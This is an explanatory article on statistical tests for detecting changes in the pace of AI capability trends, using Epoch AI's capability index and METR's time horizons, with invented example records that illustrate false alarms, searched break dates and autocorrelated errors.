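# Detecting Structural Breaks in AI Capability Trends: Methods, Assumptions and False Alarms

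## What is a structural break in a record of AI progress?

A structural break, or change point, is a date at which the process behind a series of measurements changes, so that one fixed trend no longer describes the whole series. Economists, demographers and physicists look for such dates in their data. In AI, the record is the scores of successive models on capability tests, and the question is whether those scores have risen at a steady pace or the pace changed at some point.

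Such a record is a time series: a list of measurements with a date attached to each. Analysts usually treat every score as a trend plus some noise:

score = a + b·t + noise

Here t is the model's release date, a is the starting level and b is the rate of growth. The noise is whatever pushes one model off the line, such as luck on the test questions, how the testers ran the test, or a developer's decision to release a small, cheap model. A break is a lasting change in a or b.

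The amount of noise can also change. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026), a study of the highest national life expectancy in each year since 1836, models the pace of the yearly gains separately from their scatter. A method that forces both to change on the same dates can mistake a change in scatter for a change in pace. Finding the date of a break does not explain why it happened. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (2026) finds that models with several change points outperform a single trend on 72 measurements of the helium left over from the Big Bang, but warns that this does not by itself establish a cause.

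### Four patterns that look alike at first

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and each one scores 2 points more than the last. After the sixth release, this pattern may or may not change. The scores below are invented and leave out noise.

| Release | No change | Level shift | Slope change | Smooth curve | Outlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
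| 3 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| 6 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 7 | 112 | 115 | 114 | 113 | 115 |
| 8 | 114 | 117 | 118 | 116 | 114 |
| 9 | 116 | 119 | 122 | 119 | 116 |
| 12 | 122 | 125 | 134 | 130 | 122 |

A level shift is a one-off jump, here of 3 points, after which the series grows at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, here from 2 points per release to 4. The smooth curve has no break date because its gain per release rises gradually, from about 1.5 points to about 4. The outlier is a single model that scored 3 points too high, and the models after it return to the old trend line.

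An analyst who can see the table only through release 7 expected 112 and sees 113, 114 or 115, depending on the column. If the noise is typically about 2 points, none of these is remarkable, and the level shift and the outlier give the same number. Release 8 exposes the outlier, but the other three columns are then at 116, 117 and 118. At release 9 the level shift and the curve coincide. The slope change is not well separated from the level shift until release 12, a year and a half after the change, and even then it is just 4 points from the curve.

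A slope change and a smooth curve remain hard to tell apart. If one straight line is fitted to all twelve slope-change scores, the first score lies 2.7 points above the line, the sixth 2.9 below and the twelfth 2.3 above. The same scores in the smooth-curve series show a similar pattern, lying 2.1 above, 1.5 below and 2.2 above their line. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, describes this pattern in one of its series, where the residuals are negative in the middle of the period and positive at both ends. The pattern is good evidence that one straight line is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what should replace it.

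A real change can also combine a level shift with a slope change. One of the shapes that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted to the record allows both at once.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two series figure in most of the argument about AI. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It answers a practical difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and that often happens within a year or two. No single benchmark therefore covers a long enough period to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale, using this equation for the score of a given model on a given benchmark:

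score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, the coding test WeirdML and the abstract puzzle set ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

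Nobody observes C, D or α directly. Fitting the model means finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which is possible because benchmarks overlap in the models they test. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model Q scores 73% on X, which puts its capability 10 points higher, since σ(1) is 0.73. Q scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 10 points above Q's capability. If model R scores 50% on Y, its capability must be 20 points above P's, although P and R never took the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models this way through 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

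The units are arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every C and D. Epoch AI therefore fixes two reference points, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and sets no maximum. Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the slope ratio, the usual summary of a speed-up, which is the rate of growth after the break divided by the rate before it.

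The fit also doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight-line rise in scores over time is not an artifact of the equation.

### METR's time horizon

The second series comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model spends on it, which is usually much less than the expert's time.

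METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the current suite and report that 29% of them lack a usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each model on each task several times and records success or failure.

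Next comes a logistic fit, again an S-shaped curve, this time of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve amounts to

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

The left side is the odds of success, and β sets how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. For 80% reliability, the odds must be 4 to 1, and solving for t gives h·(1/4)^(1/β), the formula METR (2026) uses. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

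Break tests work on the logarithm of the horizon, mainly because steady doubling then becomes a straight line. Suppose a horizon doubles every six months, from 1 minute to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, so on the raw scale this regular process seems to keep accelerating, and two straight lines will always fit it better than one. In logarithms to base 2, the series is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The slope of that line is the number of doublings per period, so a change in slope is a change in the doubling time. Logarithms also make it easier to handle the range of METR's figures, which run from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR also found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear one.

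Equal steps on the logarithmic scale are not always equally hard, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models progress through the easier range, the length of task they can complete could double quickly even if they are not improving any faster.

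Individual horizons are also noisier than the trend through them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warns that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

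### The frontier series

Analysts usually keep only the frontier series, which consists of the scores of models that beat every earlier model at release. Most releases are not attempts at a record. Developers also ship small, cheap and open models that trail the best by months, so an average over all releases would be a poor measure of how fast the best models are improving.

The procedure is a running maximum. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI's o1 sets a record of 142.67 in December 2024. Early in 2025, o3-mini (141.49) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.80) are excluded because they score below o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro enters the record at the end of March with 144.63.

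In Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, this filter reduced 149 models released over four years to 17 frontier points. The points are also unevenly spread. Applying the rule to Epoch's table of scores shows that the first three records were set within eight weeks of each other, around the start of 2022, and that GPT-4 set the only new record between March 2022 and February 2024. That leaves three points, counting the one at each end, for estimating how fast the frontier moved during those two years.

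In its April 2026 report, Epoch repeated its tests on series built in other ways. One used only numbered flagship releases, and others were daily series that carried the best score forward or drew a line between one record and the next. The last of these deals with the problem that more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

With so few points, a method for finding breaks can report a break where none occurred, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a real one, which is a missed change. The false-alarm rate is how often the method raises false alarms. Power is how often it reports a break that occurred, so high power means few missed changes. When the method detects a real break, the detection delay is the time between the break and the alarm.

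Reducing false alarms also makes a real change harder to detect quickly, as the invented scores can show. The figures below assume that the analyst knows the old trend line exactly and that the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and independent for each model. One rule raises the alarm whenever a release scores more than 4 points above the old line. If the trend never changes, this rule has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 releases. If the slope doubles as in the table, it has a 93% chance of detecting the change by the third release afterward. A more cautious rule waits for two such releases in a row. This reduces the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 releases to about 1%, but it also reduces the chance of detecting the change by the third release to 43%.

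On the real index, a break takes months to detect. Epoch's September 2026 trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, rises by 14 points a year. Epoch also publishes a range that it expects to contain the next record with 90% probability. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, the date of the last model used to fit the trend, models exactly on the new line would still have fallen inside that range until mid-November.

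### Why a change of pace matters

In METR's early data, the horizon's doubling time appeared to shorten from about seven months to four during 2024. Because growth compounds, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11 over two years, while a four-month one multiplies it by 64.

In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, raised the central forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible both with almost no progress since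 January and with a horizon already above the December forecast.

Whether a trend has broken also matters for safety policy. Researchers have long considered that AI systems might speed up the research that produces their successors, and one sign of this would be a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to such an acceleration. A missed change could therefore leave in place precautions suited to slower progress, while a false alarm could trigger burdensome measures unnecessarily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined whether progress had accelerated at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with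 an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Noise in data from a dozen releases could easily hide a mild speed-up at the low end of that interval.

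## How does a test find a break, and why does searching for its date matter?

To test for a break, an analyst fits the same scores twice, once with a single trend and once with a trend that changes, and judges whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. The second fit is never worse, because it has extra parameters. The usual measure of misfit is the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of each score's squared distance from the fitted line.

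### A date fixed in advance

The Chow test, which dates from 1960, covers the easiest case, in which the analyst settled on a suspected break date before looking at the scores. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture on economic time series, gives its statistic as

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − m)]

RSS₀ comes from the single trend and RSS₁ from the trend with a break. The break adds q parameters, the broken trend has m parameters in total, and n is the number of scores. The numerator is the reduction in RSS per added parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. If there is no break and the noise is independent and normal, F follows an F distribution with q and n − m degrees of freedom. The analyst reports a break when F exceeds a critical value. In a 5% test, F would exceed that value 5% of the time if there were no break.

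Chow's own version fits separate lines before and after the date, so it picks up level shifts as well as slope changes. For a change of pace alone, hinge regression is more economical. It fits two straight lines that meet at the break date τ:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + noise

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it, so the ratio of the new slope to the old is (b + c)/b. If there is no break, c = 0.

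Suppose twelve releases leave an RSS of 40 around a single line and 24 around a hinge at a date named in advance. The hinge has three parameters, one more than the line, so

F = [(40 − 24)/1] / [24/(12 − 3)] = 16/2.67 = 6.0

on 1 and 9 degrees of freedom. The ordinary 5% critical value is 5.12, so the test reports a break. A steady trend would give an F of 6.0 or more only 3.7% of the time.

That 3.7% is right only if the date was chosen without using the scores. Economists who tested for a break at the oil shock of 1974 regarded the shock as important partly because growth had visibly slowed after it, so in effect they had used the data to choose the date. Someone who tests September 2024 because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that month has the same problem if a bend in the graph drew their attention to that date.

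### Searching for the date

More often, the analyst has no candidate date and has to search for one. Epoch AI, for example, found the date of the acceleration it reports, April 2024, in the scores themselves. In the standard search, the analyst fixes τ at one candidate date, finds the best a, b and c by least squares, and records the RSS. The analyst then repeats this for the other candidate dates and keeps the one with the smallest RSS. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, used the same method at 601 grid points to look for a level of government debt above which American economic growth slows.

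Here is an invented record that fits the totals above. Its twelve releases are evenly spaced, the single line has an RSS of 40, and τ can fall anywhere from the third release to the tenth.

| Hinge at release | RSS | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 25.3 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 28.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 2.4 |

An analyst who had chosen release 7 beforehand would report a break, but one who had chosen release 5 would not. The search always selects release 7 because that date has the largest F.

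The minimum is also shallow, so even if a break did occur, this record barely narrows down its date. On the usual approximation, none of the eight dates fits significantly worse than release 7. Longer records can leave the date uncertain too. In Hansen's lecture, a regression for US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 gives the end of 1980 as the best break date. One standard method gives a 90% interval of three years around that date. Another, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best date.

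### Why the ordinary critical value fails

The 5% critical value of 5.12 applies to a single F calculated at one date. An analyst who searches for the date uses the largest of many Fs, which is bigger than a typical F even when nothing has changed. If the tests at the eight dates in the table were independent, at least one F would exceed 5.12 in about 34% of steady records. The true figure is lower, though still well above 5%, because the tests are far from independent. For example, a hinge at release 6 has nearly the same shape as a hinge at release 7 (their correlation is 0.96 after the straight-line part of each is removed).

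A deeper difficulty, often called Davies's problem after the statistician Robert Davies, is that the break date τ exists only if there is a break. If c = 0, τ drops out of the equation and every date fits the data equally well. Ordinary theory assumes that with enough data the estimate of each parameter settles near a true value, but τ has no true value if there is no break.

Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended earlier results on this problem to linear models whose noise variance is unknown, which is the situation here. For a hinge in a straight line, one can bound the chance that a steady trend with independent normal noise does as well as the observed record:

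P ≤ p + (L/π)·(1 − R²)^((n − 4)/2)

In this formula, p is the ordinary p-value, 0.037, and R² is the share of the line's RSS that the best hinge removes, 16/40 or 0.4. L measures the extent of the search. Each candidate hinge, minus its best-fitting straight line, defines a direction in space, and L is the total angle, in radians, through which that direction turns as τ moves from one end of the search to the other. For twelve evenly spaced releases and a search from the third to the tenth, L is 2.31. The bound is 0.037 + 0.095, or about 13%.

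So a result that seemed to occur by chance 1 time in 27 could occur as often as 1 time in 8. An analyst who applied the ordinary critical value of 5.12 after this search would raise a false alarm in up to 17% of steady records. Extending the search by one release at each end, so that it runs from the second release to the eleventh, raises the bound for the example from 13% to 18%. The two extra dates have this effect because a hinge near either end of the record depends on a single release, so its shape changes quickly as τ moves.

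### The sup-F test

The general remedy is to compare the largest F with the distribution of largest Fs. This is the Quandt–Andrews test, or sup-F ("sup" for supremum, the largest value). Richard Quandt proposed the statistic in 1960, but nobody knew its distribution until Donald Andrews and others worked it out around 1990.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives recalculated critical values based on 100,000 simulations. When one parameter can change and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, the critical values are 7.12 at the 10% level, 8.68 at 5% and 12.16 at 1%. The example's statistic of 6.0 is below all three.

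The share of the record left out at each end, known as the trimming, affects the result. If the midpoint is the only candidate, the 5% critical value is 3.79, close to the ordinary large-sample value. It rises to 5.65 for a search of the middle tenth of the record, 7.87 for the middle half and 9.71 if only 5% is left out at each end. An F of 6.0 would therefore pass if the analyst searched only the middle tenth, which is about one release in a record of twelve, but that is valid only if the analyst chose the range before seeing the data.

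Trimming also excludes the most recent breaks in AI progress. With 15% trimming, the search can't find a break at the eleventh of twelve releases, and sup-F would have little power to detect one that close to the end even if the search included it. The critical value is also set for a single search, so it doesn't control the false-alarm rate when an analyst repeats the search after every new release.

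Andrews's critical values also come from large-sample theory, so they can be badly wrong for short records. They were inaccurate for Hansen's growth regression, which had about 200 quarterly observations and seven parameters that could change. Its largest test statistic was 27, which is just above the 1% critical value of 26.72 and has a p-value of 0.008. When Hansen instead simulated data with the same explanatory variables and no break, the p-value rose to 0.106.

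With only twelve releases, the test result can depend on how the statistic is defined. The version in Hansen's kink article multiplies the proportional improvement by n instead of n − m, which gives 12 × 16/24 = 8.0 for the example instead of 6.0. The two formulas are equivalent in Andrews's theory because they converge as the record grows, but here only 8.0 exceeds the 10% critical value of 7.12.

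### Kinks in a trend need their own values

Another reason not to rely on 8.68 is that Andrews's theorem assumes the explanatory variables are stationary, which roughly means that they fluctuate around the same level throughout the record. In a trend line the explanatory variable is the calendar date, which only increases. A hinge also changes the line's slope without making the line jump, so the F statistic varies more smoothly between candidate dates than it does for a jump.

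These differences lower the critical value, while a short record raises it. For a very long, evenly spaced record with 15% trimming, the same kind of bound puts the 5% value for a hinge at about 6.4, well below 8.68. For twelve releases and a search from the third to the tenth, it is about 9.9. The example's F is below both values, but an F of 7 would be significant in the long record and not in the short one.

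In practice it is safer to simulate. Hansen's kink test goes as follows:

1. Fit a single straight line and keep the residuals, the gaps between the scores and the line.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The products form an artificial record with realistic noise and no break.
3. Fit a line and the best hinge to the artificial record, searching over the same dates as before, and calculate the test statistic.
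4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

The p-value accounts for the search because every artificial record goes through the full search. For Hansen's 218 years of debt data, the test statistic was 5.66, below the 10% critical value of 7.1, and the simulated p-value was 0.15, so the test did not reject a straight line. The same statistic would have been significant at the 5% level in an ordinary table of critical values, which does not account for the search.

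The theory behind this procedure also strictly requires stationary variables, and the ratio of debt to output drifts for decades. Hansen therefore checked the procedure on simulated data that kept the historical debt ratios. A test meant to raise false alarms 10% of the time did so 10.6% of the time. That result is reassuring about drift, but it is little evidence of how well the method works with a dozen residuals. For a record of AI models, the analyst can run the same check with the actual release dates. The check will still understate the false alarm rate if the simulated noise is independent and the noise in the real scores is not.

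### Information criteria

Many analysts skip the critical value and compare the line and the hinge by an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better. With normal noise, and leaving out a constant, the two best-known criteria are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters. A small-sample version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC. This extra term fades as the record grows, but it is large when k is a sizeable fraction of n.

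A line has three parameters (a, b and the noise variance). A hinge has five, if c and the date τ count as one each. For the twelve releases:

| Criterion | Line | Hinge | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 20.4 | 18.3 | Hinge, by 2.1 |
| BIC | 21.9 | 20.7 | Hinge, by 1.2 |
| AICc | 23.4 | 28.3 | Line, by 4.9 |

For the same two fits, AIC and BIC are lower for the hinge, as the ordinary F test would suggest, but AICc is much lower for the line. AICc adds a small-sample term, which is 3 for the line but 10 for the hinge because the hinge has five parameters, a lot to estimate from twelve scores.

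AIC is meant to find the model whose predictions will be closest to the truth, while BIC is meant to find the true model when the record is long. The model AIC picks may therefore include a break too small to matter. Neither criterion controls the false-alarm rate, so choosing the hinge because its BIC is lower doesn't limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% or any other fixed figure.

### How many parameters is a searched date worth?

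The scores above treat the date as one ordinary parameter. If an analyst leaves it out of the count because the software found it automatically, AICc for the hinge falls from 28.3 to 22.0 and the hinge scores better than the line. Leaving it out is a mistake because searching for the date gives the model more freedom to fit noise. The amount of extra freedom depends on whether the trend jumps or only bends.

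*Change-point model selection via AIC* (Ninomiya, 2014) found that, for jumps, AIC should add 6 for each break date instead of the usual 2. A searched date counts as three parameters because moving it past a single score can change the fit abruptly, which gives the search many separate chances to overfit an unusual score.

Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, extended the calculation to trends made of straight or curved pieces. The penalty for a date is still 6 where the trend jumps, but it falls to 2 where the pieces meet, so the ordinary AIC has the right penalty for a hinge. If the penalty for the date had been 6, the total extra penalty would have been 8, more than the 6.1 by which the hinge improves the fit, and AIC would have been lower for the line.

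The derivation assumes that each break in the model is real and works out the penalty for estimating its date. Someone testing for a break does not yet know whether there is one, and if there is none, Davies's problem returns and the derivation no longer applies. The 2 is therefore a reasonable penalty for estimating the date of an established break, but it does not protect against false alarms.

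*Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models* (Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort, 2014) likewise derives new versions of AIC and BIC for trends made of flat steps. Dates are unusual parameters in these trends because their error shrinks faster than that of the levels as data accumulate. Doubling the number of observations halves the typical error in a date, whereas halving the error in a level takes four times as many. Halving the error in a hinge date also takes four times as many. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed that when the correct shape is unknown, the guaranteed accuracy improves only with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

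The most practical experience comes from cancer statistics. The US National Cancer Institute's Joinpoint program fits connected straight lines to trends in cancer rates. In simulations in the institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)*, BIC was good at finding small changes but tended to report too many of them. A harsher version, BIC3, counts each hinge as three parameters instead of two. Its results were close to those of a permutation test, which shuffles the residuals many times to see how often chance produces as good a fit.

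The program's default is now a compromise between the two. The National Cancer Institute's formula counts each hinge as 2 + R² parameters, where R² is the share of the remaining variation that the hinge explains. The institute's *How Joinpoint Selects the Final Model* says this weighted BIC performs best on average across a wide range of situations, although each of the other methods can be better in particular cases.

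For the twelve releases R² is 0.4, so the hinge counts as 2.4 parameters, and the weighted BIC is lower for the hinge by less than 0.2. With BIC3 the line wins by 1.3. To compare all these rules, it helps to convert each into the F that this record would need before the rule favoured a hinge:

| Rule | F needed | Hinge at F = 6.0? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 3.6 | Yes |
| BIC | 4.6 | Yes |
| Ordinary F test, 5% | 5.1 | Yes |
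| Weighted BIC | 5.8 | Yes, barely |
| BIC3 | 7.8 | No |
| Sup-F, 5%, from Andrews | 8.7 | No |
| Bound for a searched hinge, 5% | 9.9 | No |
| AICc | 13.5 | No |

Every row uses the same data, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the F could report whichever result they liked. That is a good reason to name the rule, the range of dates and the parameter count in advance. Of these rules, only the bound for a searched hinge controls the false-alarm rate for this search and record length. AICc is even stricter in a record this short, so it would miss more real changes.

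### More than one break

A long record may have several breaks, and a one-break model can then put its single date in the wrong place. The Bai–Perron method searches for several dates at once. It first calculates the RSS of every stretch that could form a segment. It then finds the best division into two segments, uses those results to find the best division into three, and so on, which avoids fitting every combination from scratch. Tests similar to sup-F then compare no breaks with one, one with two, and so on until another break no longer improves the fit enough.

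The analyst has to set a minimum segment length and usually a maximum number of breaks. In a short record, the minimum length can almost determine the result. With twelve releases, there are 28 ways to place two breaks if each segment must contain at least two releases, 10 if it must contain at least three, and only one if it must contain at least four. With a minimum of five, a second break is impossible. A short minimum also causes problems, because a straight line can fit a segment of two releases exactly, however noisy the data are.

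The method works because, once a break date is set, the segments before and after it are independent. This isn't true of hinges, where each line starts at the point where the previous one ends, so changing one segment affects its neighbour. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty*, developed a search that tracks the height of the line at each break as well as the date. They also warn against finding one break, splitting the record there, and then searching each half. For changes in slope, the first date can fall midway between two real breaks, and the later searches cannot correct it. In a short record, a computer can try every combination of dates instead. Maidstone and colleagues put the practical limit for this at 100 to 200 observations, far more than a frontier series contains.

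Another family of methods replaces the sequence of tests with a fixed price per break. The best description of the record is the one that minimises

total misfit of the segments + β × number of breaks

PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, finds the best division of a record very quickly. It works through the record in order, finding the best division up to each point and permanently discarding any date that can no longer be the most recent break in the best division. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) shows that computing time grows only in proportion to the record's length if breaks keep occurring at a steady rate as the record grows. This speed is valuable for long records such as DNA sequences, but it makes no practical difference for a record of twelve AI models. PELT in its standard form also treats segments as separate, so it suits level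 shifts better than hinges.

The number of breaks found depends on the penalty β, falling from many to none as β rises. For slope changes, Maidstone and colleagues describe 2·ln(n) as perhaps the most common penalty, which is 4.97 for twelve releases. Misfit here means the RSS divided by the noise variance, so the analyst must also supply that variance. The software package *cpop* (2022), which fits connected lines, takes both as inputs.

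The choice of noise estimate can change whether the search reports a break. In the example, the hinge fit gives a noise variance of 24/9, or 2.67, so the hinge reduces the misfit by 16/2.67 = 6.0, which is enough to exceed the penalty β. The straight line gives a variance of 40/10, or 4, so the reduction is only 4.0 and the search reports no break. Each estimate assumes part of the answer, because overfitting shrinks the hinge estimate and a real break inflates the straight-line estimate. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that finds the best division for every β in a range. A break that appears across a wide range of penalties is more believable than one that appears only at the default setting.

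### Bayesian change-point models

A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities instead of a single date and a yes-or-no answer. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns probabilities, called a prior, to whether there is a break, when it happened and how large it was. Bayes's rule then multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility predicts the scores.

Assuming that a break occurred in the invented record, an analyst could give the eight possible dates equal prior probability. If each date is weighted by its best fit, which is a simplification, release 7 gets 26% of the probability, releases 6 to 8 together get 64%, and release 9 gets 10%. The analyst might instead give release 9, the first reasoning model in this record, a prior probability of 50% and divide the rest equally among the other dates. The same scores then lower release 9's probability only to 44%,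 because so few data do little to change a confident prior about the date.

The probability that there was a break at all also depends on the prior. The BIC difference of 1.16 corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 1.8, meaning that the scores are 1.8 times as probable under a hinge as under a line. This is weak evidence, which would raise the probability of a break from 50% to 64%, or from 20% to 31%.

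A vague prior for the size of the change strongly biases the comparison toward no break, even though an analyst might choose one to appear neutral. If the prior allows for enormous changes in slope, most of its probability falls on changes far larger than anything in the data, and the break model assigns little probability to the modest change that appeared. Once the range is already wide, making it ten times wider cuts the Bayes factor for a break to about a tenth.

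For trends made of flat steps, Grønneberg and colleagues proved that, in large samples, Bayesian estimates of the break date, which average over the possible dates, have a smaller mean squared error than the least-squares search. The Bayesian estimates use dates that fit nearly as well as the best one, which the search discards.

### Regimes that come back

All the methods so far treat the change at a break as lasting until the next break. AI progress might instead alternate between fast periods, when a new training method is spreading, and slow ones. A Markov-switching model describes this pattern. Each release belongs to one of a fixed number of regimes, each with its own average gain, and the probabilities of moving between regimes are fixed. If a fast regime has a 90% chance of continuing from one release to the next, it lasts ten releases on average. The fitted model gives the probability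 that each release belonged to each regime.

The analyst must choose the number of regimes. A model with two regimes has two switching probabilities to estimate, and a model with three has six. A record of twelve releases might contain only one switch, which is hardly enough to estimate how often switches happen. Extra regimes also make it easier to fit an outlier as a brief regime of its own, with a sudden fast spell followed by a slow one.

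Davies's problem is worse when an analyst tests two regimes against one. If there is only one regime, both switching probabilities have no meaning, whereas in a hinge regression with no break, only the date has none. TomDoan, in *The 'Davies' Test*, a thread on an econometrics software forum, points out that Davies's correction allows for only one such parameter. To get a p-value for a second regime, an analyst therefore has to simulate records with a single regime, fit both models to each, and compare the improvements in fit with the one in the real data.

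## Which assumptions of these tests do model releases violate?

The tests described so far treat each score as the trend plus its own error. They assume that the errors are independent, that the errors are equally variable, that scores stay fixed after measurement, and that release dates are unrelated to scores. Model releases violate all four assumptions. These violations usually cause more false alarms than the stated rate, although some hide real changes.

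### Deviations that persist

Developers often build a new model on an old one. For example, Epoch AI assumes in its notes on training compute that Grok 4 had the same pre-training (the long first stage of training) as Grok 3. If a base model is unusually good for its date, the models built on it will probably lie above the trend too. Developers also copy one another's methods and train on much of the same data.

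The choice of benchmarks can also shift all of a developer's scores in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed general capability from benchmark results and found a remaining pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Adding coding tests to an index can therefore raise the scores of all Claude models together.

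The simplest model of such dependence is

e(t) = φ·e(t − 1) + new shock

where e(t) is the deviation of release t from the trend and φ is the persistence, or autocorrelation. If φ is 0.5, a model 4 points above the line leaves the next one 2 points above it on average, and the one after that 1 point. Several models in a row then lie on the same side of the line, which looks like a bend.

Persistence inflates the F statistic in two ways. The estimated slope change varies more by chance than the ordinary formula allows, and the noise looks smaller than it is because the fitted line follows the runs. The table below gives the combined inflation for a hinge fixed in advance at the seventh of twelve evenly spaced releases. Its last column divides the F of 6.0 from the earlier invented record by that inflation.

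| Persistence φ | Inflation of F | What an F of 6.0 is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 (random walk) | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Even mild persistence takes the example well below the ordinary critical value of 5.12, before any allowance for searching.

Climate researchers have faced the same problem. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*, examined four records of global temperature. Assuming independent errors, they found several changes in the warming rate after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. They found none after the 1970s once they let each year's deviation depend on the previous year's. In one record, the warming rate rose by 53% at the best-fitting bend, from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. It would have had to double to be significant, because deviations persist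 from year to year and they had searched the data for the date of the bend. They add that a real change may still have occurred, since the record is too short to reveal a small one.

An analyst can estimate φ along with the trend, or use standard errors that allow for dependence. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) notes that Andrews's theory covers errors that are autocorrelated and have unequal variances. But Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that corrected tests can still have the wrong false-alarm rate when the errors are strongly correlated.

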